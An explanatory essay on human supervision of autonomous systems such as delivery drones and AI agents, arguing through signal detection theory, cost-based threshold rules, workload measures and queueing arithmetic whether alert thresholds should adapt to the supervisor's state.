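# Human supervision of autonomous systems: why fixed alerts fail when workload changes

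## Supervisors, alerts and the argument for adapting them

In human supervision of autonomous systems, a machine does most of a job by itself while a person, the supervisor, watches and can approve, correct or stop what it does. Delivery drones, driverless taxis, chemical plants and AI agents that write software all work this way. A supervisor often has more to watch than one person can, so the system issues alerts about whatever seems to need attention. Most alerts follow a fixed rule, but since the late 1970s engineers and psychologists have asked, in various forms, whether the machine should adjust to the supervisor's state.

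*Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supervisor watching four delivery drones on one screen. Each drone has eight readings, including its speed, battery charge and whether its rotors work, so she has to keep up with 32 figures that keep changing while she looks elsewhere. Drone 3 meets a dangerous wind just as a faulty rotor starts working again. A simple rule would be to highlight every critical reading for five seconds. If she has already seen the wind reading, highlighting it adds nothing and may distract her from the change in the rotor. If she was busy with drone 1 and has seen neither change, she needs to look at once. The drones are in the same condition in both cases, so whether the highlight helps depends on what she has already seen. Klößner, Belo and colleagues have so far tested their adaptive highlights only on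 simulated users.

Commercial pilots can supervise more than four drones at once. A pilot at the delivery company Flytrex watches up to ten over Dallas at his busiest, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a profile in MIT Technology Review. He once stepped in when the wind rose seconds after a take-off, and the drone came back safely. According to Blanks in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, pilots at Wing, Alphabet's drone company, have no joystick or live camera picture. They oversee many flights at once, follow the weather and other air traffic, and respond to alerts. The post gives no figures for how many alerts a pilot gets in a shift or how many of them matter.

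### In, on and out of the loop

The word "supervisor" covers several jobs. A supervisor who must press a key before a drone can take off is *in the loop*. If the drone takes off by itself and she can call it back, she is *on the loop*. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them.

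On one influential scale of automation, the computer acts at level 5 if the human approves, and at level 6 unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. This seemingly small difference determines what happens when a delivery drone's supervisor looks away for a minute. The approval rule keeps the drone on the ground and delays the delivery, while the veto rule lets it fly without anyone having checked it.

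Baum and Laux count a person as in the loop if the process requires their sign-off, however routine it has become. This classification describes the person's causal role and leaves open whether they are really checking. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their scheme and accordingly places human oversight, in the full normative sense, on the loop. On that reading, a person who presses "approve" all day may be necessary to the process without overseeing anything.

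Some supervisors act only when the machine refers a decision to them. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes AI agents that take most routine decisions themselves and refer exceptions, high risks and cases that need judgement of the context to a person. Passing on a decision in this way is called *escalation*. The paper classes this arrangement as "human in the loop", which is right by Baum and Laux's test for any decision on which the agent waits for an answer. The person may have no part in decisions the agent does not escalate. A supervisor who sees only escalated cases cannot spot a fault that the system has not flagged, as a supervisor with a dashboard sometimes can.

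One person can hold several of these roles at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver may still be able to set the sensitivity of the emergency braking in advance and revise it after seeing how the car behaves. Baum and Laux call this *anticipatory* involvement. Setting the alert rules for a fleet of drones is also anticipatory, provided that the person who sets them can revise them later.

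Terms such as "in the loop" have long been used in the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used "in the loop" for weapons that fire only on a human command, "on the loop" for weapons that a human can override, and "out of the loop" for weapons that act with no human input. It also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was nominally on the loop but their supervision was too limited to make a difference. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also trace "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm, and to machine learning, where the person's responses serve as training data. They warn that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, which matters more now that laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight.

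Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described being in the loop as today's default, and many expected a shift to being on the loop as confidence in the systems grows. One exception was defence surveillance, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. If the shift happens, fewer machines will stop and wait for permission, and supervisors will depend more on alerts to learn that something has gone wrong.

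### Alerts, misses and missed failures

An *alert* is any signal a system uses to get the supervisor's attention. Alarms and warnings are alerts, and so is an *approval request*, which halts the system until a person says yes or no. The *threshold* is the level of evidence or risk at which the system issues the alert, such as a given wind speed or estimated chance that a rotor is failing.

A *static alert* has a threshold, timing and form that do not depend on the supervisor's state or situation. In a batch chemical plant, the alarm limit may change from one stage to the next along with the permitted temperature, but the alert is still static because it would sound at the same moment for an idle operator as for one dealing with five other alarms. An *adaptive alert* changes its threshold, timing, form or recipient with the supervisor's state or situation. The drone screen might hold back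 a low-battery warning until the supervisor has finished with drone 1, use a sound because her eyes are elsewhere, or send the warning to a colleague. In *adaptive automation*, by contrast, the machine takes over whole tasks, or hands them back, as conditions change.

At any moment something is wrong or it is not, and the system issues an alert or it does not.

| | Something is wrong | Nothing is wrong |
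|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Correct alert | False alarm |
| **No alert** | Miss | Correct silence |

The table describes only the detector, not the supervisor. A *miss* is a real failure for which the system issues no alert. A *missed failure* is a real failure on which the supervisor does not act in time, whether or not there was an alert. People reporting on a warning system's performance can easily give the miss rate when the reader wants to know about missed failures.

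Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can lie. Out of twenty real failures, the detector issues an alert for eighteen and misses two. The supervisor acts in time on twelve of the eighteen, and she happens to spot one of the other two unaided. The detector has caught 90 per cent of the failures, yet seven of the twenty are missed failures, and only one of those seven began with a miss by the detector. In general, let *d* be the share of failures that set off an alert, *a* the share of those on which she acts in time, and *b* the share of the remaining failures that she catches by herself. The share of failures that she deals with is then

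*d* × *a* + (1 − *d*) × *b*,

which here is 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.65.

Suppose the maker now lowers the threshold until the detector catches every failure, so that *d* is 1. This also produces more false alarms. If they wear her down until she acts in time on only 60 per cent of real alerts, eight failures are missed, compared with seven at the old threshold. The arithmetic doesn't show that *a* must fall like this. Experiments and field records are needed to find out how far it falls, and when.

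### Bainbridge's irony

The best-known explanation of why trained people fail to act on real alerts, or overlook faults in plain view, is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching for rare faults and taking over when one appears.

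Citing vigilance experiments that N. H. Mackworth had published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but the same operator then has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators will not closely check equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Some plants tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

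Taking over is no easier, partly because manual skills fade without use. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator summoned by an alarm has had no such preparation. The fault is also probably unusual, so the operator needs more skill than average and a lighter load of other work. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, in which case even a prompt alert comes late.

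Bainbridge recommended more artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", but soon warned that many flashing red lights would confuse the operator. Supervisors therefore need alerts but can use only a limited number of them.

Later writers have mostly sharpened the point. In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) restate it as human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's "automation conundrum", in which the more reliable the automation is, the less its operator attends to it and the less able the operator is to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply the point to AI agents, arguing that extended use erodes the skills that oversight requires. The half-hour figure applies less widely than the irony, because it concerns displays on which almost nothing happens. A supervisor watching 32 constantly changing readings may be more likely to look at the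 wrong drone than to stop paying attention.

### The argument for adaptive alerts

If a supervisor's ability to use an alert varies, a fixed rule will work at some moments and fail at others. Klößner and colleagues argue roughly that highlighting everything critical risks overload and fatigue, and that people's spare attention varies by person and situation. The full argument has six premises, in which *workload* means the demand that tasks place on a person, relative to what the person can handle at that moment.

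1. The best threshold depends on what the supervisor can do with an alert.
2. The supervisor's workload changes, often together with the volume of alerts.
3. The supervisor's attention changes with time and with the system's record.
4. Past alerts change the response to the next one.
5. A system can estimate these changes well enough to act on them.
6. Adapting the alerts prevents more harm than it causes.

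Drivers of automated cars often need about 27 seconds to disengage from another task before they can take over, according to a review that Saghafian and colleagues cite. A warning ten seconds before trouble may help a driver who is watching the road but do very little for one who is answering messages. Workload can also rise suddenly, as when a gust front reaches all four drones at once and the supervisor gets four problems and four sets of alerts in the same minute.

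Premises 1 to 4, if true, show that no single fixed rule is always best, but not that anyone should build an adaptive one. Someone who accepts them but doubts that a machine can read the supervisor's state could instead assign fewer drones to each supervisor, improve the detector, or choose a fixed threshold more carefully. The argument therefore depends heavily on the last two premises, which some people have doubted from the start.

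Estimation is hard partly because the same behaviour can have good and bad causes. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to the tradition that Bainbridge began, argues that variation in human performance is an indispensable asset, although the field treats it as a liability. A supervisor who lets a minor warning wait because she has seen something worse on drone 2 is doing her job well, but software that times her responses may classify her as inattentive.

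Bainbridge had already collected several reasons for caution from early work on adaptive displays and adaptive automation, which bears on alerts only by analogy. An autopilot improved overall control in a complex cockpit simulator, but people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control, which suggests saving the automation for busy periods. To do that, the computer would have to calculate workload in real time, which was a serious obstacle then but is a much smaller one now. Faster computers do not reduce the other difficulties. Nobody knew how much unrequested display changes would confuse operators. Operators also had to know which tasks the computer was handling at any moment, or there would be the same confusion as in a human team that has never agreed who does what. In a 1972 study, people with little to do were content to let the computer assign most tasks, but they overrode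 it much more often when the load was heavy and help should have been most welcome.

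## How an alert threshold is set and what a fixed one assumes

The argument for adaptive alerts starts from the premise that the best threshold depends on what the supervisor can do with an alert. Engineers have usually asked only how well the detector distinguishes real failures from harmless readings. The standard tool for this is signal detection theory, which grew out of radar work around the Second World War and which psychologists later applied to people.

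### Readings, sensitivity and the threshold

In this invented example, a drone has a vibration gauge on each rotor. Readings average 100 for healthy rotors and 140 for failing ones. Each group's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so the two curves overlap. A reading of 122 could come from a rough but healthy rotor or from a failing one that still runs fairly smoothly, and nobody can tell which from the gauge alone.

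*Sensitivity* is the distance between the two curves. It is usually measured by *d′* (read "d-prime"), the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation. For this gauge, *d′* is 4. An engineer who has only the detector's record can estimate *d′* as *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. The false-alarm rate here is the share of healthy rotors that set off an alert, not the share of alerts that are false.

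Moving the threshold doesn't change the curves, so it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A threshold just above 123 catches 95 per cent of failing rotors and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of healthy ones. A threshold of 115 would catch more than 99 per cent of failing rotors but give a false alarm on nearly 7 per cent of healthy ones. Only a better detector reduces both kinds of error. With a worse gauge, on which failing rotors averaged 120, a threshold that caught 95 per cent of them would give a false alarm on 36 per cent of healthy ones.

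Setting an alert to warn earlier also makes it less accurate. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, note that the further ahead a collision alert predicts, the less certain the aircraft's paths are and the lower the alert's sensitivity. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020), in *ATC Signaling Systems*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describe the same trade-off between an alarm's accuracy and the time it leaves the operator to act.

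Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that signal detection theory classifies every situation as either signal or noise, whereas a wind can be slightly dangerous. The theory also has no category for an alert that is correct but useless. When smoke from burnt toast sets off a smoke detector, the detector is working perfectly, but the people in the kitchen call it a false alarm. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, therefore separate random false alarms from unnecessary ones, in which the algorithm judges a situation hazardous and the driver does not.

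### Why most alerts about rare failures are false

The *base rate* is how often real failures occur among the situations checked. Suppose that one rotor in 1,000 is failing and the system checks 100,000 of them. With the threshold just above 123, it catches 95 of the 100 failing rotors. It also gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the 99,900 healthy ones, which makes 999. Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts are real, or about 9 per cent. In a storm that damages one rotor in 100, the same gauge with the same threshold produces 950 real alerts and 990 false ones, so that about 49 per cent are real. With *p* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

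*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

| Threshold | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Alerts that are real, 1 failure in 100 | Alerts that are real, 1 failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 99.4% | 6.7% | 13% | 1.5% |
| Just above 123 | 95% | 1% | 49% | 9% |
| 130 | 84% | 0.13% | 86% | 38% |

When failures are rare, even the strictest threshold in the table leaves most alerts false, and it misses 16 per cent of failures. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that collision warnings in cars have the same problem with false alerts. Engineers had built systems with high detection rates and low false-alarm rates, but collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of the alarms would come before a real one. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) add in *System Operator Response to Warnings of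 Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds have this problem, and that operators often respond slowly or not at all as a result.

A threshold set as a fixed reading therefore assumes a stable base rate. A rotor that reads just above 123 has roughly a 0.4 per cent chance of failing in calm weather and a 3.6 per cent chance in the storm. These chances are lower than the shares in the table because most real alerts come from readings well above the threshold. The system could correct for the weather without any information about the supervisor, and the alert would still be static.

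That correction is harder when the data keep changing. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University monitors up to five million public health figures a day for outbreaks and reporting errors. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group's alert settings needed constant manual adjustment because data volumes and measurement standards fluctuated. The group tried thresholds that followed a rolling window of recent data, but still got tens of thousands of alerts a day. When the alerts looked uninteresting, reviewers could not tell whether the day was calm or the thresholds were badly set.

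The group dropped the threshold and instead ranked the data, with the most unexpected points first. Reviewers then worked 54 times as fast as with the older alert-based methods. A reviewer can stop reading the list when time runs out, which in effect sets a threshold to suit their workload. This works for a day's hospital figures, which can wait for a reviewer, but not for a failing drone rotor, which needs immediate attention.

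### The alarm and the person as two detectors

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) treats the alarm and the person as two imperfect detectors working in series. The alarm monitors the process. When it sounds, the operator examines the data, confirms or rejects the alarm, and acts if necessary.

Suppose the drone supervisor checks all 1,094 alerts from the calm-weather example, recognises 90 per cent of the real ones and wrongly acts on 10 per cent of the false ones. She then intervenes in about 86 real failures and 100 false alarms. Nearly half of her interventions are justified, although fewer than a tenth of the alerts were real. She still misses the five failures that did not trigger an alert, unless she happens to notice them herself. If the maker lowers the threshold to 115, she is alerted to four more failures, but also gets some 5,700 more false alarms. Whether that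 is worth it depends on how much time she has for checking, which the gauge's two curves do not show.

Designers usually choose the setting that gives the alarm alone the best balance of detections and false alarms, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best for the alarm and operator together. They expected large gains from setting the alarm to suit the operator's workload. In their model, the alarm and the operator are partly correlated detectors, which limits how much the operator's judgment can add. A supervisor who looks at the same vibration gauge as the alarm will tend to be wrong about the same rotors, so a camera picture or a sound recording may help her more than rechecking the gauge.

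The person also has a threshold, and an alarm should shift it, because a reading that would otherwise look harmless deserves more suspicion once an alarm has sounded. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tested a model from earlier research in which people shift their threshold in the right direction, but not far enough. A designer who assumes that people adjust ideally will probably set the alarm's threshold wrong.

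The closest experimental test of the main claim used a driving simulator. In *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds*, Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues (2000) paid ten drivers for making safe decisions about overtaking. A system warned them when the probability that the gap was too small exceeded a threshold. In the control condition, it never warned them. The best threshold for a detector working alone produced no misses but frequent false alarms. The best threshold for a detector and driver working as a team produced some misses but no false alarms.

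Drivers did best with the third threshold. They also did better with the low threshold than with no warnings, even though four of the ten drivers occasionally ignored a warning and tried a risky pass, possibly because of earlier false alarms. The experiment was small, and it supports only half of the premise, since the best threshold took account of a driver in general but stayed fixed whatever that driver was doing.

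### A rule for when to alert

Choosing a threshold by weighing costs and benefits is an old idea in medicine. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, discusses techniques for fitting the threshold to the situation and the purpose. An example in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns a cost of 95 to an undetected disease, 15 to a detected and treated one, and 5 to an unneeded intervention. Treating a sick patient saves 80 and treating a healthy one wastes 5, so a doctor should intervene when the risk of disease exceeds 5/85, or about 6 per cent.

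An alert differs from a treatment in that it does nothing by itself. It helps only if the supervisor acts in time and would not have done so anyway. Let *p* be the probability of failure, *L* the loss that timely action would avert, and *c* the cost of taking the supervisor's attention, including whatever suffers elsewhere while she looks. Let *r*₁ be her chance of acting in time with the alert and *r*₀ her chance without it. If the system stays silent, the expected loss is *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*₀). If it issues an alert, the expected loss is *c* + *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*₁). The alert is worth issuing when the second figure is smaller, that is, when

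*p* > *c* / (*L* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀)).

The table shows the same supervisor in three states, with *L* set at 100. The chances and costs are again invented. The last column gives each threshold as a gauge reading in calm weather. A reading of 120 leaves the odds of failure at the base rate, and each point above that multiplies them by about 1.5.

| Supervisor | *c* | *r*₁ | *r*₀ | Alert when *p* exceeds | Gauge reading |
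|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 127.5 |
| Distracted | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 126.3 |
| Overloaded | 6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 133.8 |

Distraction lowers the best threshold because a supervisor who is chatting to a colleague will probably not notice the rotor by herself but can deal with it once alerted. The alert therefore helps her more than it would help someone already watching. Overload raises the best threshold tenfold, because the alert now takes her away from other urgent problems, which makes it six times as harmful, and she is unlikely to get to the rotor in time even when she knows about it.

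Her chance of noticing the failure unaided, *r*₀, is 0.1 in both of the last two rows. Software that tracks only whether she has looked at drone 3 could not distinguish the two states, even though the threshold should move down in one and up in the other. An adaptive alert that warned sooner at every sign of inattention would do the most harm when she was busiest.

At the other extreme, when the supervisor has already dealt with a problem, *r*₁ equals *r*₀ and no probability of failure, however high, justifies the interruption. This is common in air traffic control. Ruskin and colleagues describe an FAA study in which controllers ignored most alerts about converging or low-flying aircraft, and no operational errors resulted. When controllers did act, they had usually done so before the alert. The researchers classed 81 to 87 per cent of the conflict alerts as nuisance alerts or unnecessary.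 Better radar would not have helped those controllers much, because the system had no information about what they had already seen or planned.

A threshold's net benefit in each state is the total loss averted over 100,000 rotor checks in calm weather, minus the value of the attention used. If the system keeps the attentive supervisor's threshold while she is overloaded, the net benefit is about 380 units, compared with 1,540 at the threshold that suits her state. Using the attentive threshold while she is distracted, however, loses less than 1 per cent of the benefit.

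A fixed compromise threshold of 130 secures about 98 per cent of the achievable benefit when the supervisor is attentive, 96 per cent when she is distracted and 79 per cent when she is overloaded. On these figures, it would be reasonable to choose the fixed threshold more carefully and leave it there. But if the penalty for interrupting her rose to 15 instead of 6, alerts at a threshold of 130 would do more harm than good while she was overloaded. The premise is therefore true in this example, and how much it matters in practice depends mostly on how often supervisors are overloaded and how severely.

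### When the supervisor is overloaded

When a rotor has a 10 per cent chance of failing and the supervisor is overloaded, neither silence nor an alert is acceptable if the drone can do something else. With *L* at 100, silence has an expected loss of 9 and an alert has one of 12, so the rule taken by itself might seem to recommend silence.

Suppose the drone can land itself at the nearest safe spot. Landing prevents the crash in 90 per cent of cases, but the late parcel and the trip to collect the drone add a loss of 3. The expected loss falls to 3 + 0.1 × 100 × 0.1 = 4. If the supervisor is overloaded, landing is better than staying silent when the probability of failure exceeds 3.75 per cent, and it is always better than alerting her. For an attentive supervisor, an alert is still better than an automatic landing at any probability, because interrupting her causes a smaller loss and she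 is slightly more likely to prevent the crash.

Doctors similarly choose between withholding treatment, testing further and treating at once. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived the two threshold probabilities that separate these options. Sending an alert resembles ordering a test, since someone has to look more closely before acting. With the figures above, overload removes the alert option, so the drone flies on if the probability is below 3.75 per cent and lands if it is higher.

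A designer can rely on this only if the fallback is safe. A drone over a lake has nowhere to land, and a driverless car that stops in a tunnel may create a worse hazard than the one it avoided. If a gust front makes all four drones land at once, the supervisor may have four recoveries to organise later, and the cost of 3 for each landing should include that work. The system should record each landing where she will find it when she has time, without interrupting her.

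### The case for a low fixed threshold

Many safety engineers set the alert threshold low and leave it there, because a false alarm takes up only a few seconds of somebody's time, while a miss can kill someone. A detector built this way is more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a hazard, and its behaviour does not depend on a guess about what the supervisor is thinking. Wickens and Colcombe report that designers typically reason like this, and Ruskin and colleagues find the same practice among makers of medical equipment.

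An experiment by Wickens and Colcombe supports this. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, a stand-in for flying, while they watched a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and an alert that was right about three-quarters of the time helped the pilots pick out the dangerous ones. For one group of twelve pilots, the alert produced as many misses as false alarms. For another twelve, a lower threshold produced four false alarms for every miss.

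The pilots with the lower threshold were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, with a *d′* of 3.38 against 1.89. Their tracking error was about 11 per cent smaller, presumably because they felt able to ignore the traffic display while it was quiet. Under some conditions they responded about a second later, when the aircraft had moved closer, which may have helped their accuracy. Wickens and Colcombe concluded in favour of a low threshold, though they could not fully explain such a large improvement.

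However, about half of the aircraft in the experiment were real conflicts, and about 70 per cent of the alerts at the lower threshold were true. If only one aircraft in 1,000 were a conflict, about one alert in 500 would be true at the same threshold. Wickens and Colcombe advised caution about extending their result to systems that look for very rare events. In the overtaking experiment by Lehto and colleagues, the higher threshold worked better. The two results are compatible if the best threshold depends on the base rate and on what the person is doing, as the rule implies.

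The rule already accounts for the engineers' main point. Because the loss is 100 times the cost of an interruption, the attentive supervisor's threshold is only 2 per cent, so the system should interrupt her even when the rotor is 98 per cent likely to be fine. If a crash is ten times worse still, all three thresholds fall by a factor of ten. But *L* cancels out when one threshold is divided by another, so the best threshold for the overloaded supervisor remains ten times the one for the attentive supervisor, however bad the crash. If the other drones she is trying to save would crash just as badly, the cost of interrupting her rises along with *L*, and the overloaded threshold may not fall at all.

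Part of the objection still holds, because the rule needs *r*₁, *r*₀ and *c*, which engineers rarely know even on average. An adaptive system would have to estimate them from moment to moment. The rule also treats them as fixed for each state, although frequent false alarms can lower *r*₁. A threshold that is too low is obvious from the frequent alerts, but one raised by mistake suppresses alerts, which is hard to notice until something crashes. A maker that has no good way to recognise overload and no safe fallback for the drone therefore has good reason to keep the threshold fairly low.

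## Workload and alert floods

In the hypothetical drone example, a fixed threshold worked almost as well as an adaptive one until the supervisor was overloaded, so it matters how often overload happens. Some hours are clearly busier than others, and the second premise is that alerts often increase during those hours. If they do, a threshold that suits an average hour will be wrong when the supervisor has the least time for alerts and the most is at stake.

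### What workload is

Workload is relative to what a person can handle, so it can rise because the tasks get harder or because the person becomes less able to do them, even if the number of tasks stays the same.

An experiment at Cranfield University in England shows the effect of harder tasks. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 students and researchers to watch one simulated vehicle at a time, either a car or a drone. After about ten quiet seconds, a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles approached at 15 metres a second. The participants then reported how many had approached, from where and in what order. The approaching vehicles could start from eight positions around the car, all on one level, or from 14 positions around the drone, at three heights.

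Participants rated their workload at 4.6 to 4.8 on average for the car, depending on the display, and at 5.4 to 5.8 for the drone. The drone ratings were 15 to 20 per cent higher, although in both cases participants supervised one vehicle and had at most three hazards to report. Ratings differed more between participants than between car and drone. Some of that spread probably reflects how people use rating scales, but some may mean that the same drone was more work for one participant than for another.

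Stress is a person's reaction to threat or pressure, and it can be high when workload is low. For example, a supervisor who has lost contact with a drone above a school may be stressed but have nothing to do except wait. Tiredness reduces how much a person can handle, so supervising the same four drones is a heavier workload at the end of a night shift than at the start.

Companies tend to manage tiredness through rotas and breaks. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a reply to questions from US Senator Edward Markey, describes 12-hour shifts for the staff who advise Aurora's driverless trucks, with three or four days on and then three or four off. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, uses a questionnaire before every shift to ask its remote staff whether they are well rested. These measures may keep exhausted people off duty, but companies cannot use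 them to predict when a rested person will have several vehicles waiting for help at once.

### Four ways to measure it

The most familiar measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Wang and colleagues used. After a task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. In the full version, they also judge which of these mattered most, and those judgements are used to weight the total score.

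The questionnaire is cheap and covers parts of the experience that no instrument records, but supervisors answer it afterwards and their ratings average over the whole period. Each rating in the Cranfield experiment combined ten quiet seconds and a sudden convergence of vehicles into one number. A supervisor who was idle for 50 minutes and overwhelmed for ten might reasonably rate the hour's workload as moderate.

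Two questionnaires can also partly measure the same thing, in which case their scores will correlate whatever the person's actual state. Wang and colleagues found in all six of their conditions that people who reported a higher workload also rated the situation as more demanding (correlations between 0.55 and 0.90). They interpret this as a stable link between workload and awareness of the situation. However, they also cite a study of licensed control room operators in which ratings of situational demand fell on the same statistical factor as NASA-TLX ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort.

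Researchers can instead give people a small extra task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. People who respond more slowly or miss some of the lights presumably have less capacity to spare. This gives a reading every few seconds, but the extra task adds to their workload, and conscientious people may neglect either it or their main job. The task may also test the wrong capacity, since a supervisor whose eyes are fully occupied could still respond promptly to a beep.

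*Utilisation*, the share of time a person is busy, is easier to measure because most systems already log when someone opens and closes a request. It misses work the log doesn't record, such as watching a trend or remembering that drone 2 will need attention soon. It also counts easy and hard minutes equally.

Physiological signs such as pupil size, heart rate and brain activity can be measured continuously without giving the supervisor an extra task, but many things besides workload affect them. Pupils change with the light, and the heart speeds up with fear or coffee, so a sensor may detect a change in the supervisor without showing whether she has too much to do.

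### How many vehicles one person can supervise

The *fan-out model* is a simple way to estimate how many vehicles one person can supervise, based on how long a vehicle can go without attention and how long each intervention takes. If a drone flies for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person should be able to supervise ten drones, giving each one minute in every ten.

The model ignores that several drones can need attention at once. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) describes a correction by the engineer Missy Cummings and colleagues, who added the time that vehicles spend waiting. A vehicle waits while the supervisor deals with others, works out what is happening with this one, and fixes its problem. Once the model included these waits, the estimated number of vehicles one person could manage fell by 36 to 67 per cent. On that basis, an estimate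 of ten drones would fall to between three and six.

Bahodi and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with results from 21 people, mostly students. Each participant did four rounds of two and a half minutes, supervising three or six simulated robots on a map, with or without warning icons beside it. Every five seconds, a robot began to stray from its route. If the participant didn't redirect it within six seconds, it either corrected itself or stopped.

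With six robots, the median participant had two robots stop without warnings and none with them. People took about two seconds longer to correct a stray robot without warnings than with them when there were six robots, and about one second longer when there were three. With warnings, doubling the number of robots from three to six made no detectable difference to response time. The warning icons seem to have spared people most of the extra searching that more robots would require.

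This is good evidence that alerts can reduce workload under favourable conditions. The warnings were never false, and the experimenters kept the rate of problems at one every five seconds, regardless of the number of robots. Supervisors of six robots therefore had more places to look but no more problems to solve. In a real fleet, doubling the number of robots will usually about double the number of problems. An icon that shows the supervisor where to look doesn't give her time to attend to two robots at once.

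Wang and colleagues found something similar with a vest that vibrated to show where each hazard was coming from. Participants rated their situational awareness higher with the vest than with screens alone. Their workload did not rise detectably, although a study of 18 people could easily have missed a modest rise. Again, participants supervised only one vehicle in each trial, so the alerts never competed for their attention.

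### Why waiting times shoot up

When alerts do compete, they form a queue, and queues behave in a way that few people would guess. Suppose that one supervisor takes a minute on average to handle a request, and that requests arrive at random at a rate of *u* per minute. Then *u* is also the share of her time that she is busy. Call the average wait *W*. A request spends *W* minutes waiting and one minute with the supervisor, so at *u* requests a minute there are on average *u* × (*W* + 1) requests in the system at any moment. A new request finds that many ahead of it. Each of them takes another minute on average, so

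*W* = *u* × (*W* + 1), and therefore *W* = *u* / (1 − *u*).

This assumes many short handling times and a few long ones. If every request took exactly a minute, the waits would be half as long.

| Share of time busy | Average wait, varying handling times | Average wait, exactly one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| 80% | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
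| 95% | 19 minutes | 9.5 minutes |

When a supervisor goes from being busy 90 per cent of the time to 95 per cent, the average wait for the vehicles more than doubles, but a manager looking at the logs would see little difference. This is a further weakness of utilisation as a measure of workload, because at the high loads where the danger lies, a small rise in utilisation means a much longer wait.

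Drones in a small fleet wait less than the formula predicts, because a drone that is already waiting sends no further requests. With random timing, the ten drones from the fan-out example wait about two minutes on average, twice as long as the help takes. The average wait is about 43 seconds with six drones and 13 seconds with three. If a drone with a failing rotor can wait only half a minute, three drones may be manageable but ten are not, even though the supervisor of ten nominally has a sixth of her time free.

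The formula stops working when requests arrive faster than the supervisor can handle them. Suppose requests normally arrive every two minutes, and a storm triples the rate for 20 minutes. A supervisor who handles one request a minute gets through 20 in that time while 30 arrive, so ten are waiting when the storm passes. Once requests return to the normal rate, she needs another 20 minutes to clear them. If she had been busy 90 per cent of the time before the storm, the same backlog would take 100 minutes, because she would have only six spare minutes in each hour. An alert flood can therefore outlast its cause, and it lasts longer when the supervisor is normally busier.

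It is also optimistic to assume that alerts arrive at random, because alerts that share a cause, such as the gust front, arrive together. In an industrial plant, a single blocked pipe can disturb the pressure, temperature and level in every vessel connected to it, and each disturbance may have its own alarm.

### The Milford Haven refinery

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A vessel had been filling with liquid hydrocarbons because its outlet valve was shut. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the UK's Health and Safety Executive, the control system showed that valve as open. The summary concludes that the excessive number of alarms, one of the problems it lists, made the operators' response less effective.

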